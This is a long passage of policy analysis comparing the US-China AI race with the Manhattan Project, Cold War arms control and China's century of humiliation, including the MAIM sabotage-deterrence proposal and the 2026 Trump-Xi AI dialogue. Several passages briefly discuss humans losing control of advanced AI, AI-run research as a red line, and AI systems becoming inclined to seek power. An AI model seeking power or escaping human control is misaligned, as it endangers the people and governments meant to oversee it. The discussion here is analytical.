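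A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. Despite its military-sounding name, it consists of four officials who already had other jobs, and it has no budget or legal authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its tasks is to put the accord into practice, and Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that it might let the industry set up its own regulatory body. When the companies signed the accord, it had no timetable and no penalties for breaking it (Stan, 2026).

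Neither the accord nor the Force is modelled on the Manhattan Project's structure in any important way. Groves controlled his contractors and was responsible for the result, whereas under the accord private companies choose what to build, pay for it, sell it and hire the people who check it.

### What private companies already spend

The Manhattan Project needed a government partly because an atomic bomb had no commercial buyers before 1945, so nobody else would have paid for it. In 2019, Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state could fund a single technical project on that scale, and probably only in wartime. No AI project at the time had close to that much funding.

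That has changed. American GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so a programme that took the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4 percent would cost about $128 billion a year. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet, Google's parent company, $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. Using the midpoint of each range, these forecasts total about $505 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP, roughly four times the project's peak share.

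The comparison is rough because the $505 billion includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, but leaves out Microsoft, Oracle and many smaller companies. Even if only half of that sum went on AI data centres in the United States, the share would still be about twice that of the Manhattan Project. Single deals have also reached the project's scale. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in one funding round.

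A shortage of money is therefore no longer a reason for a state-led programme. The remaining arguments concern security, safety and who should be in charge, and private wealth makes some of these problems worse. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026) that the two cases differ mainly in who pays and why. The state created the bomb, whereas AI grew out of the search and advertising business and now depends on Wall Street for its growth. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have shareholders as the Manhattan Project's physicists did not, warn of existential risk, people suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their own position.

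### The case against a crash programme

Critics infer from the companies' lead that the government should stay out. A takeover would mean moving researchers from well-paid jobs into a secret laboratory, and Martin and Halina doubt that a modern democracy could do that in peacetime. Defenders can answer that no such move is needed. Aschenbrenner imagined something closer to a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A joint venture is more realistic, but it weakens the argument from security and legitimacy, because the same companies would still do most of the work.

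A state-led programme would also have difficulty with talent. The original project benefited from physicists who had fled Europe in the 1930s. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a large fraction of the top researchers in an American AI project would have to be Chinese nationals. Excluding them would lose the programme much of its expertise, while admitting them would make secrets harder to keep. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws a different lesson from the same history, that talent and steady research funding mattered most. A government that accepted this lesson would spend more on universities and visas and less on a secure facility.

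The programme's goal is also unclear. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that they had succeeded after the test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945, but there is no such test for AGI. The Commission defined AGI in a single sentence both as AI that is "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. The White House uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, while Hammond uses it more narrowly for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects. Depending on the definition, a president could declare success today or wait for decades.

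A better-designed programme could choose a more exact target, such as an AI system that can do all AI research without human help, which is the most important threshold in Aschenbrenner's argument and one that developers could test for. Martin and Halina's related worry, that nobody understood the principles of intelligence well enough to justify a crash effort, is also weaker now. Developers have since found that models keep improving with more computing power, data and training, which money can help provide. However, Hendrycks and colleagues think that safeguards for today's models have only limited reliability, and that controlling such systems would require constant adjustment as they changed. A crash programme might therefore reach its technical goal well before anyone knew how to manage the resulting system.

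Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about how China would react. They picture the project as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and easily visible by satellite, with the stated aim of dominating everyone else. They argue that China would not wait for American orders and might attack or sabotage the site before the project succeeded. In 1942 the United States was already at war, and it hid its project from its enemies as well as it could. A programme that Congress debated and funded in public would not have that secrecy, and it could push a hesitant rival into racing.

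Supporters of a state-led programme doubt that restraint would achieve much. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was. Private data centres are visible from space too, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. If China's leaders fear American superintelligence, they have reason to fear it whether a company or the state builds it. This is a fair reply, but they would also infer from a declared state programme, as they would not from a company's data centre, that the American government intends to use the result against them. How much difference that would make depends on what China is already doing. The Manhattan Project is a warning against overestimating a rival, because its scientists feared a German bomb that turned out to be nowhere near completion.

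A race can also change how much danger people accept. Hendrycks and colleagues write that when the project's scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They fear that officials racing a rival to superintelligence might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* makes the broader moral objection that wartime secrecy suppressed scientists' dissent and drew science into the service of state power.

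Martin and Halina see one strong similarity between AI and the Manhattan Project, in what happened after the engineering succeeded. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of the project's scientists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race if it did, but the government used it anyway. Researchers who want the state to take charge of superintelligence because they distrust their employers should expect to have similarly little influence over its use.

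## The Cold War analogy and the choice between winning and managing an arms race

The Cold War ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union and without a war between the superpowers. Americans who want to win the AI race focus on the collapse. They argue that the United States should outspend China and keep advanced technology away from it, as it did with the Soviet Union. People who want to manage the race credit deterrence, hotlines, inspections and treaties with stopping two hostile powers from destroying each other, and think AI needs something similar.

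### The case for winning

Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that Democrats and Republicans generally agree that the contest over AI is comparable to the one with the Soviet Union. They do not all draw the same conclusion from the comparison. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House select committee on China, argued in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article that the United States must win the competition with China, not merely manage it. They praised Ronald Reagan for setting out to win the Cold War, and wanted Washington to spend 4 or 5 percent of GDP on defence and tighten limits on China's access to Western technology. They were writing about the whole rivalry, but the same reasoning supports spending more on AI and selling China fewer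 chips.

The history gives them some support. By American estimates, the Soviet military took about 15 percent of national output in the mid-1980s, more than twice the American share, and the Soviet economy was much smaller. Through a committee known as CoCom, the United States and its allies also embargoed exports of weapons, machine tools and computers. Soviet engineers copied IBM's machines and never caught up. But some firms in allied countries broke the embargo to win business. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviets equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

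Historians disagree about how much American pressure contributed to the Soviet collapse. Soviet military spending was already enormous before Reagan took office and did not jump in response to his build-up. The planned economy had been slowing since the 1970s, the oil price roughly halved in 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened Moscow's hold on republics that wanted to leave. American pressure may have worsened all these problems, but it is hard to show that it was decisive.

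China would also be much harder to exhaust than the Soviet Union was. Its economy is around two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and by standard estimates it spends less than 2 percent of output on its military, far below the Soviet share. An AI data centre, unlike a tank division, may also pay for itself, so pushing a rival to build more of them could make it richer.

Denying China technology is more promising, because advanced chips are hard to make and few companies can make them. But China can retaliate in a way the Soviet Union could not. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

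### The case for managing

In 2023 Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the first limits on nuclear arsenals, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison called for talks with China on controlling AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes up their argument and traces how nuclear arms control came about. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States was well ahead and enlarged its stockpile to stay ahead. As the Soviets caught up, both sides built forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. From the early 1960s they were in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side could win a nuclear war, so neither had a reason to start one.

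The United States and the Soviet Union both sought an advantage through larger weapons, several warheads on one missile, and better defences. Each improvement threatened to upset the balance between them, and the two governments eventually found it safer to limit these weapons and defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range weapons.

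The agreements did not depend on trust. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside, so experts developed a detector to distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI.

People who favor winning the arms race can also cite the INF Treaty. NATO began deploying its own missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviets agreed to give up theirs. The pressure probably helped, although a treaty still had to be on offer. Nuclear arms control is also a weaker model since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the meeting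 as potentially either historic or a quickly forgotten photo opportunity.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, although military AI could become the object of one. Many also think it would be a mistake to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They cite the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of shared alarm like that after Hiroshima. Verification is also a concern throughout the literature.

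This agreement is more telling because Hatz included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Her sample therefore leans towards people who find the analogy useful, and even they do not want to copy the institutions. The same lean is a reason to give somewhat less weight to her conclusion that the analogy remains valuable. She argues that it supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, shows which past mistakes to avoid, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss.

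One of the mistakes was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues explain that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and they contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty now. If it holds, the United States has little reason to accept limits while it leads, and China has good reason to suspect any limits that would freeze the American lead. That would change if both governments came to believe that uncontrolled AI endangered them no matter who built it.

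### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is a problem for both lessons. A state arms to make itself safer, which makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms as well. Both states can end up worse off even if neither intended to attack.

Suppose each government can either race, by developing AI as fast as possible, or hold back enough to test and secure its systems. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

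| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

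The table describes AI only if four conditions hold. Being first must bring a large advantage; otherwise neither government would prefer leading alone to shared restraint. Racing must do harm, through accidents, war or wasted money; otherwise shared restraint would be no better than a shared race. The governments must be unable to check and enforce an agreement. They must also control the pace themselves, which is doubtful when private companies build the models. In the contest over economic adoption, racing does little of this harm, so there is little need for restraint.

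Loss of control also changes the table. If a country that raced alone would probably lose control of its own system, its result might fall from 4 to 2. Each government would then prefer to hold back as long as it was confident that the other would too. That problem is easier to solve because it requires reassurance rather than punishment. In a paper described in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further, using game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it raises the risks of great-power conflict and loss of control, and undermines liberal democracy.

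The Cold War also lasted long enough for each side to punish the other for breaking a treaty, and the expectation of punishment made agreements easier to keep. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, the loser may be unable to retaliate, which would remove this restraint. People who expect the race to end this way therefore have more reason than the nuclear powers had both to race and to fear the result.

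The rankings in the table also reflect only what leaders believe, which can be wrong, as the false alarm over a "missile gap" shows. Investment in safety can also raise the overall risk, according to a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, because developers become confident enough to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the same model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

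### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that an American crash programme would invite a Chinese attack. They tried to turn that danger into a source of stability with a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. The rival might use it to develop weapons that overcame the state's nuclear deterrent, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect any major power to act before either happened, first by spying on the project, then by secretly degrading its training runs, and finally, possibly, by attacking the data centres. A government that expects this response has less reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make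 the threat more predictable by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some verification. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

They think this situation is already emerging, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, but adds that they would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and reliably disrupt them. The second condition looks easier to meet. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that large data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that chip supply chains are fragile.

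Under MAIM a state threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and say that critics should not judge pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less reassuring, because by September 2026 the United States was at war with Iran and the war had greatly reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. China is also far stronger than Iran and has nuclear weapons.

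Arnold objects that neither country can see enough of the other's progress. Analysts can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, as the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 showed. It may also come quickly, and in several companies at once. A government could mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or fail to notice a real one. A side that expected such an attack might strike first. Spying meant to keep the peace could also be used to steal a rival's methods and speed up the race.

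Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and verification would reduce it. They also say that most projections give rivals months or years to react between the start of full automation and superintelligence. They are right that the danger predates the proposal, but this does not show that threats of sabotage make things better. A state that took the policy seriously would have to prepare its attacks in advance, and the other side might discover and misread those preparations.

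Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, and Hendrycks and Khoja quote it. A state that stops its programme to avoid an attack loses the programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack never comes. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that refrains from attacking keeps its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could still be useful if it slowed the rival, made it spend money on protection, and steered it towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a delaying tactic, but it gives up much of the deterrence that the comparison with MAD seemed to promise.

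Another dispute is over the red line. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion as the threshold and add that vagueness can help. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But an attack on a grid is visible, whereas companies hand over research to AI gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a rival had crossed the line.

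*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the relevant leaders already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms will probably make it temporary. It adds that states might train AI systems to favour them and police their rivals, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not expect MAIM to last, but they want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

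That hope brings the proposal closer to arms control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international halt to frontier AI development, which signatories would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Yudkowsky wanted agreement first, whereas MAIM starts with the threat of force in the hope that agreement will follow. The nuclear precedent is closer to MAIM, since deterrence came before the treaties, but the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before signing them.

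### Chinese readings of the Cold War

Hatz searched only for works in English, so her review covers little of Chinese views. Chinese officials regularly accuse the United States of a "Cold War mentality", by which they mean dividing the world into blocs, treating every gain for China as a loss for America, and restricting trade in technology. In April 2022, Xi told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, that this mentality would only wreck the framework for global peace. The *People's Daily* made the same complaint about AI in its rebuttal of the Sputnik comparison.

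The complaint is about the American strategy for winning. Chinese leaders are much more comfortable with talk of managing. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi describes the aim as a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The term "strategic stability" comes from nuclear strategy, where it means a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Xi uses it more broadly, to include trade, law enforcement and Taiwan. The phrase also suits Beijing, since a stable relationship would presumably involve fewer American chip controls.

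Chinese leaders fear the Soviet Union's fate, as Americans who hope to exhaust China might expect. But Xi's best-known explanation of the collapse blames wavering ideals and the party's loss of control over the army rather than financial strain. He gave it in a speech to party officials in December 2012, excerpts of which circulated abroad. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to demand loyalty but no particular reason to spend less on AI. Some Chinese leaders may also worry about being drawn into a ruinous race, but the speech is not evidence of that.

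### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses a new name for AI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News reported that there were no major breakthroughs, but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw the working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

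The press called the AI channel a hotline, which is a fair but limited comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed a ban on most nuclear tests and nine years before the first limits on their arsenals. Fujimoto and Benz class steps of this kind as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation but set no limits, and they think it may be too early for AI arms control proper. The White House and Chinese announcements did not define an AI incident, and a channel is of little use if each side decides for itself what it must report.

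The two leaders also disagree about how much there is to discuss. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries had launched the dialogue anyway, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

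In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global rules. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

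This goes beyond what Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because an officer who approves a list of targets is involved in the decision whether approval takes seconds or a day of checking. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but no such military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

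Washington is still trying to win the AI race. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips in the same week that the two leaders embraced at the airport. The United States also tried to both win and manage the arms race during the Cold War, keeping its embargo in place while it negotiated over missiles. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

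## The century of humiliation and the Chinese fear of missing a technological revolution

The United States came out ahead in all three episodes that Americans cite, the Moon race, the race to build the atomic bomb and the Cold War. Chinese leaders, by contrast, take their main historical lesson about AI from a century of defeats. In the official account, China was once a leading civilisation, declined because it missed the industrial revolution, and must not miss the next one.

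### From the Opium Wars to 1949

In the early nineteenth century, British merchants bought far more from China than they could sell there. They made up the difference with Indian opium, which was illegal in China. In 1839 a Chinese commissioner destroyed British merchants' opium at Humen, near Guangzhou, and Britain sent a fleet. Its steamships could carry guns up rivers against wind and current, and Chinese war junks could not stop them. Under the 1842 Treaty of Nanjing, China gave up Hong Kong, opened four more ports to foreign trade and paid 21 million silver dollars. Modern Diplomacy's *Ghosts of the Past* recounts how Britain and France then won a second war and imposed harsher terms, including a legal opium trade, while Russia took territory. The Chinese call these agreements the unequal treaties because China signed them under threat and got almost nothing in return.

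Chinese officials did try to catch up. From the 1860s, the Self-Strengthening Movement bought warships, built arsenals and sent students to American universities. American Affairs' *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture* quotes Feng Guifen, the scholar who supplied the movement's philosophy, as writing in 1861 that China had only one thing to learn from the barbarians, "strong ships and effective guns". By 1890 China had the world's eighth-largest navy, and when it went to war with Japan in 1894, most European newspapers expected it to win. Japan destroyed or captured China's best fleet within months and took Taiwan. American Affairs calls this defeat the dynasty's "Sputnik moment" because it finally persuaded most scholars that China had fallen behind.

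Eight foreign powers occupied Beijing in 1900, the dynasty collapsed in 1911, and warlords divided the country. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and in 1937 launched a full invasion, starting a war that killed 15 to 20 million Chinese. In the official chronology, the humiliation ended in 1949, when Mao Zedong's Communists won the civil war.

The Communist Party blames foreign aggression and the dynasty's corrupt rulers for all this, and treats technological backwardness as the weakness that let the aggressors in. In June 2014, Xi Jinping told China's two national academies of science and engineering a version of the story in which the Chinese had the knowledge but failed to use it. In the early eighteenth century, he said, the Kangxi emperor had Jesuit missionaries survey the empire, and after ten years they produced a map as good as any in the world. The court kept it secret, while the missionaries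 took their data home and published it, so Europeans came to know China's geography better than the Chinese did.

### "Backwardness brings on beatings"

Chinese schools teach the lesson through a saying that openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* translates as "Backwardness brings on beatings by others" and traces to Stalin. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet industrial managers that Russia's enemies had beaten it repeatedly because it was backward, and that the Soviet Union had ten years to close a gap of fifty or a hundred. Germany invaded ten years later, as that deadline ran out.

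In his speeches on AI, Xi conveys the lesson mostly through his choice of words. The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, has held two study sessions on AI, and state media published summaries of what Xi said at each. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) translates the summary of the first session, held in October 2018, which says AI would help decide "whether China can seize the opportunities" of a new industrial transformation. At the second session, in April 2025, Xi said China needed to "win superiority in the field of AI". The summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), adds that China must concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software, and build AI systems that it controls from top to bottom.

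Xi returned to the subject twice in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relied on the *South China Morning Post*, reported that he compared AI's effects to those of the industrial revolution in a speech to ministers and provincial leaders on 20 January. The version that the party journal *Qiushi* published in April contains neither that comparison nor the word "epoch-making". It describes AI as the leading example of a new technological revolution that is changing how people produce, live, learn and work. The party edits speeches before it prints them, so he may well have said both things, but the published text is the safer guide to policy. On 30 January he spoke to the Politburo about the industries of the future. The official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the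 CCP Politburo*, shows that he tied these industries to "national rejuvenation" and to "seizing the high ground in science, technology, and industry".

None of these texts mentions the Opium Wars, but the word "rejuvenation" links them to that history, since it means recovering what China lost after 1839. "Major changes unseen in a century", another of Xi's stock phrases, uses the same Chinese word for a changed situation that the Self-Strengtheners used to explain why the empire had to adapt. But the talk of seizing opportunities also has other origins, so a Chinese leader who had never thought about the Opium Wars might still talk about AI in much this way. Marxists believe that history moves through stages which people can speed up. In the 1980s Chinese officials were also reading *The Third Wave*, by the American futurist Alvin Toffler, which describes a technological revolution that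 would follow the industrial one.

When addressing foreigners, Xi is more explicit about the industrial revolution and vaguer about who suffered from it. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which he said had brought "a giant leap" in development. He presented these as gains for everyone. But later, when he asked for help for poorer countries, he warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", which implies that there was an earlier injustice.

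### Dependence as a weakness

Chinese leaders have good reason to distrust foreign technology because suppliers have cut China off before. In the 1950s the Western embargo on trade with Communist countries was stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. The Soviets filled much of the gap and promised to help China build an atomic bomb. In June 1959, as relations worsened, they refused to hand over a sample weapon. The next year they withdrew their experts, many of whom took the blueprints with them.

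In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and within weeks ZTE had stopped most of its business. President Trump lifted the ban that summer, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and replaced its board. Later that year Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told senior members of China's legislature that the ban was a disaster China must avoid repeating. His lecture, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), recommends that China develop its own AI chips, software and theory. Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and from 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China.

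American officials would answer that ZTE had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea and then lied about it, and that the chip controls exist to keep AI out of China's military. These are serious reasons, but they do not weaken the Chinese argument that dependence gives a foreign government power over China, whatever its reasons for using it. Beijing had reached this conclusion before the controls. Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* dates the drive for self-reliance in chips to the last decade and finds that it sped up especially after the controls.

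The Opium Wars are a poor match for the chip controls, because Britain fought to make China buy and the United States is refusing to sell. A closer match is the 2025 remark by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, that exports of some chips would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", which, according to openDemocracy, brought the opium trade to mind. Beijing therefore has grounds for suspicion whether Washington withholds chips or offers them, and it has acted on that suspicion. When the American government relaxed its ban on the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, Chinese officials shunned the chip, according to Tom's Hardware. This hurts a country short of computing power, though it also protects Huawei's sales.

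### "Two bombs, one satellite"

Chinese leaders also start their story of how to escape dependence with the Soviet withdrawal. China's scientists carried on alone and code-named the bomb project 596, after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal. They tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later, and launched a satellite in April 1970. The Chinese call the effort "two bombs, one satellite", where one "bomb" is the nuclear weapons and the other is the missiles that carried them. China was poorer than most of its neighbours, but it had joined the nuclear powers by devoting its best people and scarcest materials to a few priority projects.

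Officials call this method the whole-of-nation system. Deng Xiaoping revived part of it in 1986, after four scientists from the weapons and satellite programmes urged him to respond to American and European high-technology plans. The resulting 863 Program ran for over twenty years and, unlike Mao's projects, aimed at technologies with broad industrial uses. Xi speaks of a "new" whole-of-nation system and invoked it at the Politburo's AI session in 2025. In the full text of his 30 January 2026 speech, he calls for "extraordinary measures" to solve "chokepoint" problems, which involve technologies that foreigners can withhold.

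The new version leaves much more to business. In the same speech Xi says that companies are the main source of innovation and that many future industries emerge from firms' step-by-step breakthroughs, although he also calls the centrally owned state enterprises the "national team". Kristy Loke, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, says that the government provides strong support but accepts that the market delivers the core breakthroughs, and that DeepSeek's success did not change this approach. If she is right, China's programme has less in common with the Manhattan Project than "two bombs, one satellite" did.

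The precedent offers limited encouragement to a government that wants to make its own chips. American Affairs credits the programme with showing that Chinese science could achieve breakthroughs "under tightly defined military objectives". A few dozen bombs were enough to deter an attack, whatever they cost, but an AI industry needs millions of reliable, affordable chips, and the standard keeps rising as foreign firms improve theirs. China's bomb-makers also knew that a bomb was possible, because four other countries had already built one.

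The popular story also leaves out that the scientists succeeded partly in spite of the system that now takes the credit. They did much of their work during and just after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt from 1958 to industrialise in a few years, which caused a famine that killed about 30 million people. During the Cultural Revolution that followed, Mao's supporters persecuted scientists, including leading contributors to the bombs and the satellite. At one nuclear centre, 30 employees killed themselves and 310 others were injured, some permanently.

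### Di Dongsheng's rural strategy

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with government officials, draws a different analogy from the party's past. In the civil war the Communists were too weak to hold the cities, so Mao built up support in the countryside and took the cities last. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di argues that Chinese companies are doing something similar by giving their models away. Each country and developer that adopts a free Chinese model weakens the hold of the American firms that charge for theirs.

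Di contrasts this with the approach of American developers. He compares them to Daoists seeking immortality and says they expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment and become godlike. He likens Chinese firms to craftsmen, who improve mines, ports, hospitals and workshops one at a time and live on what customers pay them. He expects the American boom to end in a crash before 2030. His account of chips also follows Mao, who predicted in 1938 that the war with Japan would pass from Japanese offensive through stalemate to Chinese counter-attack. Di thinks that the American offensive in chips began around 2017, that it has now reached a stalemate, and that China will probably counter-attack within five years.

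He thinks the race will be decided outside both countries, where more than six billion people live, because the side that gets their data and money will improve its AI faster. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese cars, household robots, teaching systems and medical tools into as many countries as possible, "even at a loss if necessary".

One weakness of the analogy is that Mao's peasants gave him recruits, grain and taxes, whereas a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers need not send its maker any data or money. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, make this point about DeepSeek and add that serving many users directly takes computing power that China lacks. Di's plan works better for robots, cars and paid services, which bring in revenue and often data. His confidence in Chinese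 algorithms rests partly on a claim that the Chinese have an innate talent for mathematics, which he supports with photographs of competition winners. His doubt that general models would ever match experts also seems mistaken now, since by late 2026 the leading ones were making discoveries that Hammond compared to Fields Medal work.

Di is an influential professor, and his essay is not government policy, although parts of it resemble what officials have said. Tan was already recommending in 2018 that China export cheap AI to Asia, Africa and South America. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and application centres run jointly with regional organisations such as the African Union. Xi described this as a "symphony of international cooperation". Di wants China to approach the same countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality, an awkward phrase given Chinese memories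 of foreigners seizing China's land.

### How the policy differs from the American ones

The American analogies suit a country that is ahead and fears losing its lead or wants to finish off a rival, while the century of humiliation suits one that starts behind. Its lesson implies that China can accept being some months behind in the best models as long as the gap does not become permanent, but that dependence is dangerous even in good times. Sputnik and the Manhattan Project suggest a burst of effort with a clear end, whereas Chinese leaders want to close many gaps at once, over decades, and care as much about factories as about laboratories.

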